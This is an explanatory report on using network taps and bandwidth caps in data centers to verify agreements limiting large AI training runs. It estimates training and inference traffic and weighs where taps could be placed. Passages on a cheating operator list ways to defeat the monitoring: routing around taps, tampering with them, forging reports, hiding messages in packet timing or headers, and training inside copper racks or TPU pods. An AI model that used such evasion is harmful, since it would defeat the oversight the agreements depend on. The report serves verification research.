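# Detecting large-scale AI training by tapping data-center networks

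## What the taps are meant to show, and the networks they would watch

A network tap is a device that copies or measures the data crossing a network link. In the last few years, AI governance researchers have been studying whether taps could help police an international agreement to limit the training of large AI models, which the parties would see as a shared danger. Each party would want to know what the others' data centers were doing, and much of the evidence travels over the cables between AI chips.

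The operator of a data center under such an agreement might declare the building and its chips, and say that the chips only answer users' requests. The verifier, perhaps a rival state or an international inspectorate, has to judge whether that is true. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on the subject (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI) gives the example of an operator who insists, "I'm only using these chips for inference." To check this claim, the verifier needs a difference between training and inference that is visible in network traffic. Counting the chips is not enough, because most chips that can run a model can also train one. Nor is looking at the operator's public products, because a model being trained in secret has no users yet.

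### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into a prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training changes the weights, one step at a time. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of text. In the backward pass the chips work back through the model's layers from the errors in those predictions and compute the gradient, which holds a correction for every weight and is therefore about as large as the model. A large training run keeps many copies of the model busy at once, each on its own share of the batch, so the copies must now exchange their gradients. Then every copy updates its weights in the same way. In the simplest form, with N copies,

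w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ is the gradient from the first copy, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Engineers call the exchange that delivers this sum to every copy an all-reduce. In ordinary training it happens at every step, and a run has thousands or millions of steps.

Inference does not change the model's weights. The model runs a forward pass over the user's prompt and then another for each token of the answer, with no backward pass to compute gradients, so copies serving different users have nothing to exchange. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) base their whole approach on this. They estimate that for DeepSeek-R1, a large model, training needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication between copies as inference does.

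The qualifier "between copies" matters because a large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips that share a copy constantly exchange intermediate results, whether they are training or serving. How much they exchange depends on how the operator divides the work. Data parallelism, the arrangement described above, runs several complete copies of the model on different data. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers and passes the output of one group to the next. Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and the system sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

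Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism produce heavy traffic in both training and inference. Only the traffic between data-parallel copies clearly separates the two, so a verifier must know where one copy ends and the next begins. This can be hard to determine. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites the way the Chinese developer DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models. Each unit that generated answers covered 18 nodes, where a node is one server with several AI chips. A verifier who treated each node as a separate copy would see heavy traffic between copies even though no training was taking place.

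### Four networks

This traffic runs over several networks, which differ in speed, in reach and in how much a tap on them could reveal.

| Network | What it connects | What a tap there could capture |
|---|---|---|
| External links | The data center and the outside world | Prompts and answers, instructions that start jobs, diagnostics, administrators' logins |
| Storage network | AI servers and the systems that hold files | Datasets on their way to the chips, models as they load, checkpoints (saved states of a model) |
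| Scale-out network | Nodes and pods, over Ethernet or InfiniBand | Gradients between copies, and the internal traffic of any copy that spans several nodes |
| Scale-up links | Chips within a node, a rack or a pod of Google's TPU chips, over very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink | Intermediate results, above all from tensor parallelism |

A pod here means a group of nodes or racks that has fast internal links and can hold at least one working copy of a model. Engineers call traffic on the external links "north-south" and traffic inside the building "east-west".

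Real data centers do not always separate these networks as the table does. Cankaya stresses that there is no standard layout. In some Nvidia clusters the storage network shares switches with the general Ethernet network, while in others each has its own. The verifier has to make sure that every path that matters has a tap somewhere along it. Gradients normally cross the scale-out network, so it is the obvious place to look for training. But a tap there misses traffic that stays on the scale-up links, which can connect more than 9,000 chips in a single TPU pod. Cankaya warns that a complete frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending anything past a scale-out tap.

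The external links carry far less data than the internal ones, and none of what the chips exchange while computing. But any output the operator wants from the chips must eventually leave through these links, unless someone physically carries it out of the building.

### Three jobs for a tap

Researchers have proposed three different jobs for a device on these links, and success at one says little about the others.

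One approach is to measure traffic and classify the workload. The tap counts bytes and packets and records their timing, and the verifier infers from volume and pattern what kind of work the chips are doing. This is the least intrusive option because nobody has to read the contents, but a clever operator may be able to manipulate the inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the MIRI report behind the summary, judges that classification from non-invasive measurements is probably difficult against a well-resourced state. The report suggests it could work better if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would supply correctly labeled examples of the site's own workloads.

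A device in the line can also enforce a bandwidth cap that is low enough to make large-scale training impractical but high enough to let answers through. The verifier then does not have to guess what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a connection to everything else that is fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat such limits as a simpler alternative to taps, because a limit depends only on the amount and rate of traffic, whereas taps usually collect its content. If "tap" is used more broadly, an active tap, which receives the signal and sends it on again, could either collect traffic or limit it.

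A tap's most demanding job is to record what traffic passed. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint for checking later whether the operator presents the same data, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the data. Weeks later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where a check compares it with the work the operator declared. Unlike classification, this can show which computation took place, not just what type it resembled.

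What the verifier needs from the taps depends on the rule. An "inference only" rule is the easiest to check, because any sustained exchange of gradients breaks it, and either classification or a cap applies directly. A ban on training above a threshold is harder to check. Agreements would probably state the threshold in arithmetic operations, but a tap measures bytes, so the verifier must also know how many chips took part and for how long. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a kind of bookkeeping, in which the operator accounts for its chip-hours and the verifier checks that too few remain unexplained for a violation. Their report also notes that a cheat could spread one large run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the accounting must cover small data centers too.

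Traffic volumes alone cannot verify a rule that permits only declared training runs or only approved models, because an approved run and a forbidden one can look the same in network traffic. The 2026 working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives this as the main reason for capturing evidence of individual workloads, since, for example, the share of chip time that goes to training reveals little about whether the training followed the rules. The goals in its companion document, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, include distinguishing inference from training and confirming that an operator deploys only whitelisted models.

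### Where the proposal came from

The earliest detailed plan for this kind of verification, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), relied on software built into AI chips rather than on taps. The software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, and inspectors would sample some chips and check that the recorded training had produced the snapshots. The plan was meant to support rules on total training compute, training data, the share of reinforcement learning and the finished model's test scores. Its main weakness was that it required security features missing from many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in use.

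A separate device avoids that problem, because its makers can design it for security alone and the operator can add it to existing machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, made such devices one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside security features on the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In their report, the verifier has four questions to answer. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it? Did that work obey the rules? Did the known data centers do any large undeclared work? Are there hidden data centers? Taps help answer the first and third. For the second, Baker and colleagues propose tests on separate, secured chips, and for the fourth, tracking chips from the factory onward.

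In the tap layer that Baker and colleagues sketch, the verifier has tamper-evident taps installed on the connections of every AI chip or, less ambitiously, of every server. The taps log random samples of everything that goes in and out, including the kernels, which are the small programs that the chips execute. They have to sample because recording all the traffic at these speeds would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less for each tap. On machines that both sides have secured, the verifier then reruns some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the operator says they do. Finally, the verifier checks whether the kernels, data and declarations together fit the claim that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. To do this, it could work out what traffic the declared code should produce, or work back from the captured kernels to the code behind them. Baker and colleagues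 call this last step an unsolved problem.

They also acknowledge hardware limits. Taps on individual chips would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary links such as NVLink, so someone would have to redesign equipment that sits beside the chip or shares a package with it. Server-level taps are more practical but capture less, and may work better as a supplement to re-running the declared work than as a guarantee on their own. They expect that even the best monitoring of this kind would suit only agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of unexplained computing. They list classification only as a supplement because it is too coarse to answer any of the four questions in full.

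The engineering studies of 2026 address a narrower problem. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that hashes everything crossing the data center's external links, rather than monitoring individual chips. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the computation. Cankaya's own research note describes what tapping each of the other networks would take. Sarbakysh and Moskvin limit bandwidth instead of examining the traffic's contents, and test this on two servers with four chips in total. They also report that Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototypes with physical taps.

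As of early December 2026, no public agreement relied on network taps, and no government had announced a pilot. Diplomacy was at a much earlier stage. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with both Chinese and Western contributors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring what cooperation on verification might be possible at all. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, sensibly concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that because the technical tools are not ready, governments that agreed on a pause now would most likely have to switch off their data centers and rely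 on inspectors and satellite images. Working verification tools, including taps, could later allow the data centers to reopen.

### Two parties that distrust each other

Almost all of this work assumes an operator, which many papers call the prover, that cooperates in public and may cheat in private. Shavit borrowed the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for such a party: it will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The assumption helps the verifier a good deal. In the formulation of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an operator has no reason to cheat when

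(probability of detection) × (cost of getting caught) > (expected gain)

so the verifier need not make cheating impossible. Random checks may be enough, because the operator has to stay hidden every time and the verifier has to succeed only once. Against that, a state can build a replica of the monitoring system and rehearse an attack in secret until it works.

According to Cankaya, such an operator could route traffic around the taps, tamper with them before or after installation, or forge, delay or drop their reports. It could also hide a message in traffic that passes through the taps, for instance in the exact timing of packets or in header fields whose values nobody checks.

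The operator has reasons for suspicion too. Model weights, training data and customers' conversations all cross the tapped links, and a tap that sent plain copies to a rival government would let it spy on the operator, which is why hashes are preferred. Cankaya and colleagues add that the operator must be able to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. In their design, a passive optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator its own copy of every bit the tap sends, and the operator can recompute the hashes from its own data.

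An honest operator can also fail a check. A mismatched hash may point to a hidden training run, or to a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cheats could explain away violations if the parties excused every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement would not last long if they treated every mismatch as a violation. The working draft therefore calls for tests to establish how often innocent errors occur, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that moves from a mismatch to fuller disclosure and ends with a finding of error or malice. Its author concedes to a reader who raised the issue that the draft does not address the danger of a government and its companies building a data center unknown to the verifier, which would have no taps.

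## How much traffic training and inference produce

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the all-reduce that sets training apart from inference. Engineers often arrange the N copies in a ring, and each copy cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. In every round, a copy sends one piece to the next copy in the ring and receives a different piece from the previous one. During the first N − 1 rounds it adds each piece it receives to its own version and passes on the sum, until every copy holds one fully summed piece. In another N − 1 rounds the finished pieces travel around the ring until every copy has all of them. If the gradient has size G, each copy has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size G/N:

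data sent per copy per step = 2 × (N − 1)/N × G

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 671 billion weights. At two bytes for each correction, G is 1.34 terabytes (TB). Each copy sends 1.34 TB per step if there are two copies in the ring and 2.35 TB if there are eight, and the amount never exceeds 2.68 TB however many there are. If a step takes 10 seconds, each copy sends between 134 and 268 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on average. Because the amount levels off so quickly, the verifier can learn almost nothing about the number of other copies from one copy's traffic and has to count them separately.

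Sarbakysh and Moskvin get about 260 GB/s for the same model and step time, but they count differently. They assume that each copy of the model sends its gradient once and receives one of the same size, and they add the two directions together. This is exact for a ring of two copies. In a large ring, the two directions total about 537 GB/s, so their estimate is low by up to a factor of two. The error hardly matters because they then round the estimate down to 100 GB/s.

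The number of chips that share a copy matters much more. Each chip holds part of the weights and exchanges gradients only for that part. If 72 chips share a copy in a large ring, each sends about 3.7 GB/s. DeepSeek spread its model over far more chips in a real training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 chips, with 16 pipeline stages and groups of 64 chips for the experts. One set of experts therefore occupied 1,024 chips, and the cluster held only two sets. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured time of 19.9 seconds per step. By the ring formula, each chip sent about 1.3 GB of gradients per step, or 66 megabytes per second (MB/s) on average, on a network link that can carry 50 GB/s. The true figure was somewhat higher, since the layers outside the experts existed in more than two copies. Even so, a verifier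 would have been wrong to expect gradients to fill every link.

### Prompts and answers

A copy of a model that serves users only has to exchange text with the outside, which takes little bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second, the order of magnitude of the benchmark results they cite. At two bytes per token, roughly the size of a token's ID number, the whole group needs 1.4 MB/s.

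Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips produces 96 MB/s of traffic, 67 times as much, although it generates only about half as many tokens. The estimate starts from DeepSeek's published averages, in which an eight-chip node that generates answers outputs about 14,800 tokens a second. Cankaya assigns 26 of the unit's 32 nodes to generating answers and 6 to processing prompts, which gives 385,000 output tokens a second.

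The gap comes from the extra data sent with each token. A service that streams its answers may send each token in its own message, along with an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and several other fields. In the OpenAI format that Cankaya uses as an example, the message delivering the token "Hello" is 228 characters long, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. If the same unit sent only the tokens, at two bytes each, it would need just 0.77 MB/s, and the two estimates would agree to within a factor of two.

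The ratio of training traffic to inference traffic therefore depends heavily on the message format. Training that sends 268 GB/s of gradients produces about 190,000 times as much traffic as inference that sends bare tokens, and about 2,800 times as much as inference that sends packaged ones. These groups differ in size, so a comparison per chip is fairer. With the 66 MB/s from DeepSeek's real run, the ratio per chip is about 3,300 for bare tokens and 175 for packaged ones. Training produces far more traffic in every case, but the well-known factor of 100,000 assumes a particular step time, copy size and message format. A verifier who wants the widest margin could ask the operator to add the packaging on the users' side of the tap, so that only bare tokens cross the monitored link.

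### Traffic inside a model copy

All these ratios apply to traffic crossing the boundary of a model copy. Inference also produces a lot of traffic inside each copy. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh et al., 2025) counts the messages that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, produces under tensor parallelism. Each time the model runs, each of its 32 layers needs two all-reduces and the layer that reads in the tokens needs one more, for a total of 65. Processing a prompt of 128 tokens took 65 all-reduces of about 1 MB each. Generating an answer of 128 tokens took another 8,255, of 8 kilobytes (KB) each. By the paper's formula, this comes to about 200 MB on four chips, for an answer that would fit into 256 bytes. Pipeline parallelism on the same four chips would need about 13 MB.

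Operators have good reason to keep tensor-parallel traffic on the scale-up links. When Xu and colleagues moved a model with 3 billion weights from four chips in one node to eight chips in two nodes, the time per output token rose from 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. This traffic therefore seldom reaches the scale-out network, in training or in inference.

Two studies found different main sources of training traffic because they covered different links. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the bytes on every link and found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of all traffic when they trained models with 39 to 145 billion weights. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports on only the traffic that enters the data-center network. There, the exchange between data-parallel copies dominates, with 7.5 times the volume of pipeline traffic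 for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. Gradients are the main traffic on the scale-out links of a dense model, one in which every token uses all the weights.

For mixture-of-experts models they are not, because a large group of experts does not fit on one node. In DeepSeek-V3 each token goes to nine experts per layer. Zhao and colleagues describe a token at this stage as a list of about 7,000 numbers, which travel out to the experts at one byte each and come back at two:

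(1 + 2) bytes × 9 experts × 7,000 ≈ 189 KB per token per layer

Over 61 layers, this comes to 11.5 MB per token. A DeepSeek node that generates 14,800 tokens a second produces 1,850 per chip, so each chip must send and receive roughly 21 GB/s of expert traffic. Zhao and colleagues explain that when DeepSeek serves users, all of this traffic passes through the network cards, which puts it on the scale-out network. DeepSeek's 18-node units for generating answers exchange it among 144 chips. The units for processing prompts exchange it among 32, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

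Training the same model may well have put less traffic on each link. During training, DeepSeek allowed each token to visit experts on at most four nodes and sent it to each node only once, which lowers the maximum to 84 KB per token per layer. The run processed 273 billion tokens a day, which implies that the forward pass generated up to 8 GB/s per chip. The backward pass should have added about as much again. On this estimate, gradients made up only around one percent of the traffic on the scale-out network. For a model like this, a verifier learns little from the total volume on those links unless it first excludes the traffic within each copy of the model.

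### KV caches and model loading

Some inference produces heavy traffic even between copies of a model. Inference has two phases. Prefill processes the prompt, and decode generates the answer token by token. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for all the text it has already processed in a KV cache. The two phases suit different hardware, so large services now commonly run them on separate groups of machines and send each request's cache from the prefill group to the decode group. Each group holds a complete set of weights, so this transfer runs between copies of the model.

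A cache is far larger than the text behind it. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates its size as

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the KV heads are the parts of each layer whose results the model stores. For Llama-3-70B and a text of about 4,000 tokens, this gives 1.3 GB. Designers can shrink it considerably. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B but only 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version.

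Researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University report in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) that one eight-chip machine running the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 32,000-token prompts produces about 7.5 GB/s of cache. A prefill cluster of 512 chips would have to send out about 475 GB/s, more than a whole copy of DeepSeek's model sends in the training example above. Newer hybrid models, in which most layers keep only a small, fixed amount of state, produce 0.3 to 1 GB/s per machine on the same prompts. The researchers calculate that 32 prefill chips running a trillion-weight hybrid model would send 1.6 GB/s on average.

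*Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* argues that the links can stay busy even as caches shrink, because total demand follows the number of simultaneous requests and their length. AI agents add to this traffic. When an agent receives the result of a web search, it adds a few tokens to a long history. The service often then moves the cache for the entire history to another machine, although it has computed only the new part. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that for one application in Alibaba's production records, over one week, moving the cache typically took 1.10 times as long as the prefill.

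Loading a model is the other large flow. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's model is 671 GB, half of what each copy sends per step when two copies train together. An inference server normally loads a model only when it starts or switches models, although reinforcement learning requires a similar transfer each time it sends new weights to the machines that generate text. Model loading and cache transfers run mainly in one direction, whereas gradient exchange is heavy in both. A tap that records the direction of traffic therefore gives the verifier one way to distinguish gradient exchange from the other two.

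The table puts these flows on a common scale. Most entries are calculated from the published figures above, so they are accurate to within about a factor of two at best.

| Flow | Where it runs | Average per chip | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert traffic, DeepSeek-V3 generating answers | Within a copy | 21,000 MB/s | Zhao and colleagues; Cankaya |
| Expert traffic, DeepSeek-V3 training, forward pass | Within a copy | Up to 8,000 MB/s | Zhao and colleagues |
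| KV cache, MiniMax-M2.5, 32,000-token prompts | Prefill to decode machines | 940 MB/s | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Gradients, DeepSeek-V3 training | Between copies | At least 66 MB/s | Zhao and colleagues; *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| KV cache, hybrid model with a trillion weights | Prefill to decode machines | 50 MB/s | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Answers, 250 bytes per token | Copy to users | 0.4 MB/s | Cankaya |
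| Answers, 2 bytes per token | Copy to users | 0.02 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |

In the table, gradient traffic falls between two kinds of cache traffic. If a verifier draws the boundary around a single copy of the model, ordinary cache transfers can therefore look as large as training traffic. If the boundary encloses both a prefill group and the decode group it feeds, those transfers stay inside and only text has to cross.

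### Patterns in time and space

Training traffic has a regular pattern, which is a clue in addition to its volume. Li and colleagues followed one chip through a training step of a model with 145 billion weights. The chip alternated between sending and computing, in blocks of nearly constant length. Each micro-batch, one of the small portions into which pipeline parallelism divides a batch, produced one block in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. In runs with data parallelism, each step ends with the gradient exchange. For dense models, the researchers could work out which chips would communicate, and how much, from the model's design and the division of work alone. In production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips at a partner company, communication took up as much as 20 to 55 percent of a step, depending on the model.

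Expert traffic is less predictable because it depends on which experts each token is sent to. But Li and colleagues found that traffic returning from the experts mirrors the traffic sent to them, and that the backward pass repeats the pattern of the forward pass, since each token has to go back to the experts it used. Inference has no backward pass, so a tap with a detailed view of expert traffic could in principle use this repetition to recognize training even where the gradients are too small to stand out.

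The same pairs of chips communicate at every step. In a ring, each chip sends to one neighbor. In a tree, another common arrangement, partial sums pass up through a hierarchy and the result comes back down. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) measured this repetition in a record of a real training run on 256 chips. Of 65,870 instances of sets of flows competing for the same links, only 1,488 were distinct.

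These regularities are clear enough to detect on a busy production platform. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a tool that helps a cloud provider find slow training jobs without access to customers' code. It uses records that switches can already supply, which give the source, destination, time, size and duration of each data flow. The tool first groups chips that communicate with one another and treats each group as a job. It then looks for longer pauses in the traffic, which mark the boundaries between training steps. It classifies a pair of chips as pipeline neighbors if their flows within a step are all the same size, and as exchanging gradients if the flows have several sizes. With one minute of records, the tool identified the jobs and their division of work with 100 percent accuracy and reconstructed the timing of the steps to within 0.3 percent.

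This is encouraging for a verifier, but the tool had an easier task than a verifier would. It ran on a training platform, where it could assume that any group of communicating chips was a training job. A verifier couldn't assume this, because an inference service spread over several nodes would also form a group. The platform's customers also had no reason to disguise their traffic.

Inference traffic is irregular in its timing because it starts when users send requests. *SARA* (2026), a design for allocating chips to AI agents, models cache transfers as a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events that arrive at random. Real traffic may be more irregular than this model assumes, since *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes requests that come in bursts and vary enormously in length. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), inference mostly sends small to medium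 messages, with a few megabytes for each exchange among experts, while training produces many medium to large flows at once.

Some of the sharpest contrasts in the networking literature are between training and general cloud computing, not between training and inference. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference abstract about Alibaba's training network, contrasts a few periodic bursts of 400 gigabits per second on each host with the millions of small flows of general cloud computing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) likewise contrasts the predictable detail of training traffic with the randomness of traffic in traditional cloud data centers. These contrasts are weak evidence of how training differs from inference, because ordinary cloud traffic, such as a website's, is a poor stand-in for the traffic of a language model that occupies 144 chips.

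During inference, such a model also produces regular bursts of traffic, because its chips exchange data in every layer for every token. These bursts are much more frequent than those in training. Zhao and colleagues calculate a best case of about 15 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3 on its existing network, compared with 19.9 seconds for a training step. Inference copies also have no reason to synchronize, whereas in ordinary training every copy must finish its exchange before any can move on. Regular bursts are therefore better evidence of training when they occur in many copies at the same moment.

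### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured training and inference traffic between two rented nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a single Ethernet link that can carry 12.5 GB/s. For the training measurements, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model for 400 more steps each. They split the weights across all four chips, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic between the nodes averaged 1 to 3 GB/s.

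The inference tests covered three services. Llama 2 70B, answering text requests, produced about 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s) of traffic between the nodes. An image generator handling one request every two seconds peaked near 700 kB/s. A video generator produced less traffic than the image generator because it spent much longer computing between bursts. Traffic for every service began with a spike as the model loaded. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and the main comparison plots five-minute averages, so the training traffic appears as a flat line and the individual bursts, which last milliseconds, are not visible.

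The gap between 1 GB/s and 10 kB/s is a factor of 100,000, which matches what the researchers had estimated for DeepSeek-R1, but the agreement is partly luck. They describe no inference run that spread one model over both nodes. The text model ran on a single node, and they note that all their models fit on one or two chips, so during inference the link between the nodes had almost nothing to carry except requests and results. The experiment confirms that serving users needs little traffic between copies of a model, including for images and video, which had been an open question. It does not test the harder case of a single copy split across the monitored link.

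Formulas from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the traffic if Llama 2 70B had been split between the two nodes. The text workload produced answers of about 500 words at one request every two seconds, or some 330 tokens a second. With pipeline parallelism, the link would have carried about 10 MB/s, a thousand times what Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured. With tensor parallelism across all four chips, it would have carried about 1.3 GB/s in each direction, which is within the range of their training runs, if the chips could have kept up that pace over Ethernet.

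## Choosing where to place the taps

The two-node experiment had only one link to monitor, but in a real data center the verifier can draw the boundary in several places. Cankaya compares the options using the same unit as in the estimate of user traffic, 256 Nvidia chips in 32 servers. NVLink connects the eight chips in each server. Cables run from the servers to a first layer of switches, called leaf switches, then to a second layer, called spine switches, and from there to other units.

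A tap on these internal networks captures only traffic that crosses its level. Taps between units record traffic from one unit to another, but not traffic among the 256 chips within a unit. Taps between the leaf and spine switches capture some of that internal traffic, but miss traffic between servers that share a leaf switch. If a model is small enough to fit in one server, an operator could train 32 copies inside a single unit, and the gradients would never reach a tap between units.

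The table lists the possible locations from the edge inward, treating Cankaya's unit as a pod. The rates and costs come from that research note or follow from its figures, except for the rate inside a rack, which is for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 and follows from Lockwood's notes on the hardware.

| Location | What passes there | What a tap there misses | Data rate per chip, each way | Materials, as a share of facility cost |
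|---|---|---|---|---|
| External links | Prompts, answers, job instructions, logins | Everything the chips exchange while computing | 0.0004 GB/s on average, for answers | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Datasets, models being loaded, checkpoints | Gradients, and extra use of a model already loaded | 0.75 GB/s on average, 12.5 GB/s at most | 0.3–0.75% |
| Between pods | Gradients, and the internal traffic of copies that span pods | All work inside one pod | 50 GB/s at most | About 0.2% |
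| Between switches in a pod | The same, plus traffic between groups of servers | Work inside a rack, or among servers on one leaf switch | 50 GB/s at most | Up to about 1.5% |
| Scale-up links in a rack | Intermediate results, above all from tensor parallelism | Work on a single chip | 1,800 GB/s at most | No estimate |

Cankaya argues that perfect capture at the external links would make the other taps unnecessary, because an operator cannot start a job or collect its results without communicating with the chips. In practice, though, an operator could hide small messages in permitted traffic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also considers external traffic a weak signal because it contains no gradients. An operator could also train a forbidden model and keep it in the building until the operator abandoned the agreement.

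Storage taps would make this harder, because a training run normally has to read a dataset and save checkpoints, and an undeclared model has to be loaded from somewhere. But files on drives inside the servers would not cross the storage network, so inspectors would have to check or remove those drives. Only taps on the links between chips could record the training itself.

### Copper racks and TPU pods

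A splitter can copy the light in an optical fiber, but copying a signal from a copper cable takes active electronics and probably the vendor's help. Cankaya therefore expects the links between leaf and spine switches to be the lowest practical place in the network for a tap in most data centers. Taps there would miss traffic that stays within a group of chips joined by copper, which matters when the group contains many powerful chips.

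Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 chips this way. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that the newest version, Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies already running the racks. By Lockwood's figures, each rack can move about 260 TB/s over its internal links and 28.8 TB/s over its scale-out links, so taps outside the rack could capture at most a tenth of the traffic it is built to carry.

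A rough calculation gives an idea of how much training an operator could hide in one rack. Lockwood puts its peak training speed at 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, at eight-bit precision. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the token uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

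At 40 percent of peak speed, a single rack would finish this training run in about 80 days without sending any gradients past a tap on the scale-out network. Its roughly 21 TB of fast memory should be enough to hold the model and the extra numbers that training requires. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take the same rack more than six years. For now, a developer could train a very capable model inside one copper rack without the taps detecting it, but the largest runs would take too long.

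Cankaya is more worried about a successor, the NVL576, and writes that it could train a model at today's frontier in a single rack. Nvidia has since changed the design. In 2025 the name referred to one rack, which Data Center Dynamics reported would reach 5 exaflops in training. At 40 percent of that speed, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 19 days and the run of 10²⁶ operations about 19 months, so the claim was true of some strong models but not of the largest. The name now refers to eight racks of 72 chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that copper connects the chips within each rack and optical links connect the racks, which gives a verifier fibers to tap. They expect Nvidia to make only a few of these systems, for testing.

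The next true increase in the size of a copper rack is Kyber, with 144 chips. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that circuit-board problems have delayed Kyber to 2028. The next day, Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia had denied the delay.

| System | Chips joined by copper alone | Status in late 2026 |
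|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | 144 | Planned; reported delay to 2028, which Nvidia denies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL288 | 288, in two racks | Planned |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 72 in each of eight racks, with optical links between racks | Prototype based on older chips; low volume expected |
| Feynman NVL1152 | Probably 144 in each of eight racks, with optical links between racks | Years away |

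The Decoder describes the prototype in the table. The plans for the NVL288 and NVL1152 are from Patel and colleagues, who warn that the roadmap is likely to change.

Google's TPU pods are a bigger problem, and they are already in use. The largest have more than 9,000 chips, over four times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Google rates a full pod of its seventh-generation chip at 42.5 exaflops. At 40 percent of that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 68 days, which supports Cankaya's warning that a whole frontier run could fit inside one pod. Splitters would be hard to add to the many optical links within a pod, because Google sends light in both directions through the same fiber and has little signal strength to spare.

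If no one finds a way to tap such pods, the verifier would have to rely on the external and storage taps. Cankaya expects these taps to matter more as copper racks grow. For chips that no method can cover, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties switch the hardware off and continuously verify that it stays off.

### What the taps would cost

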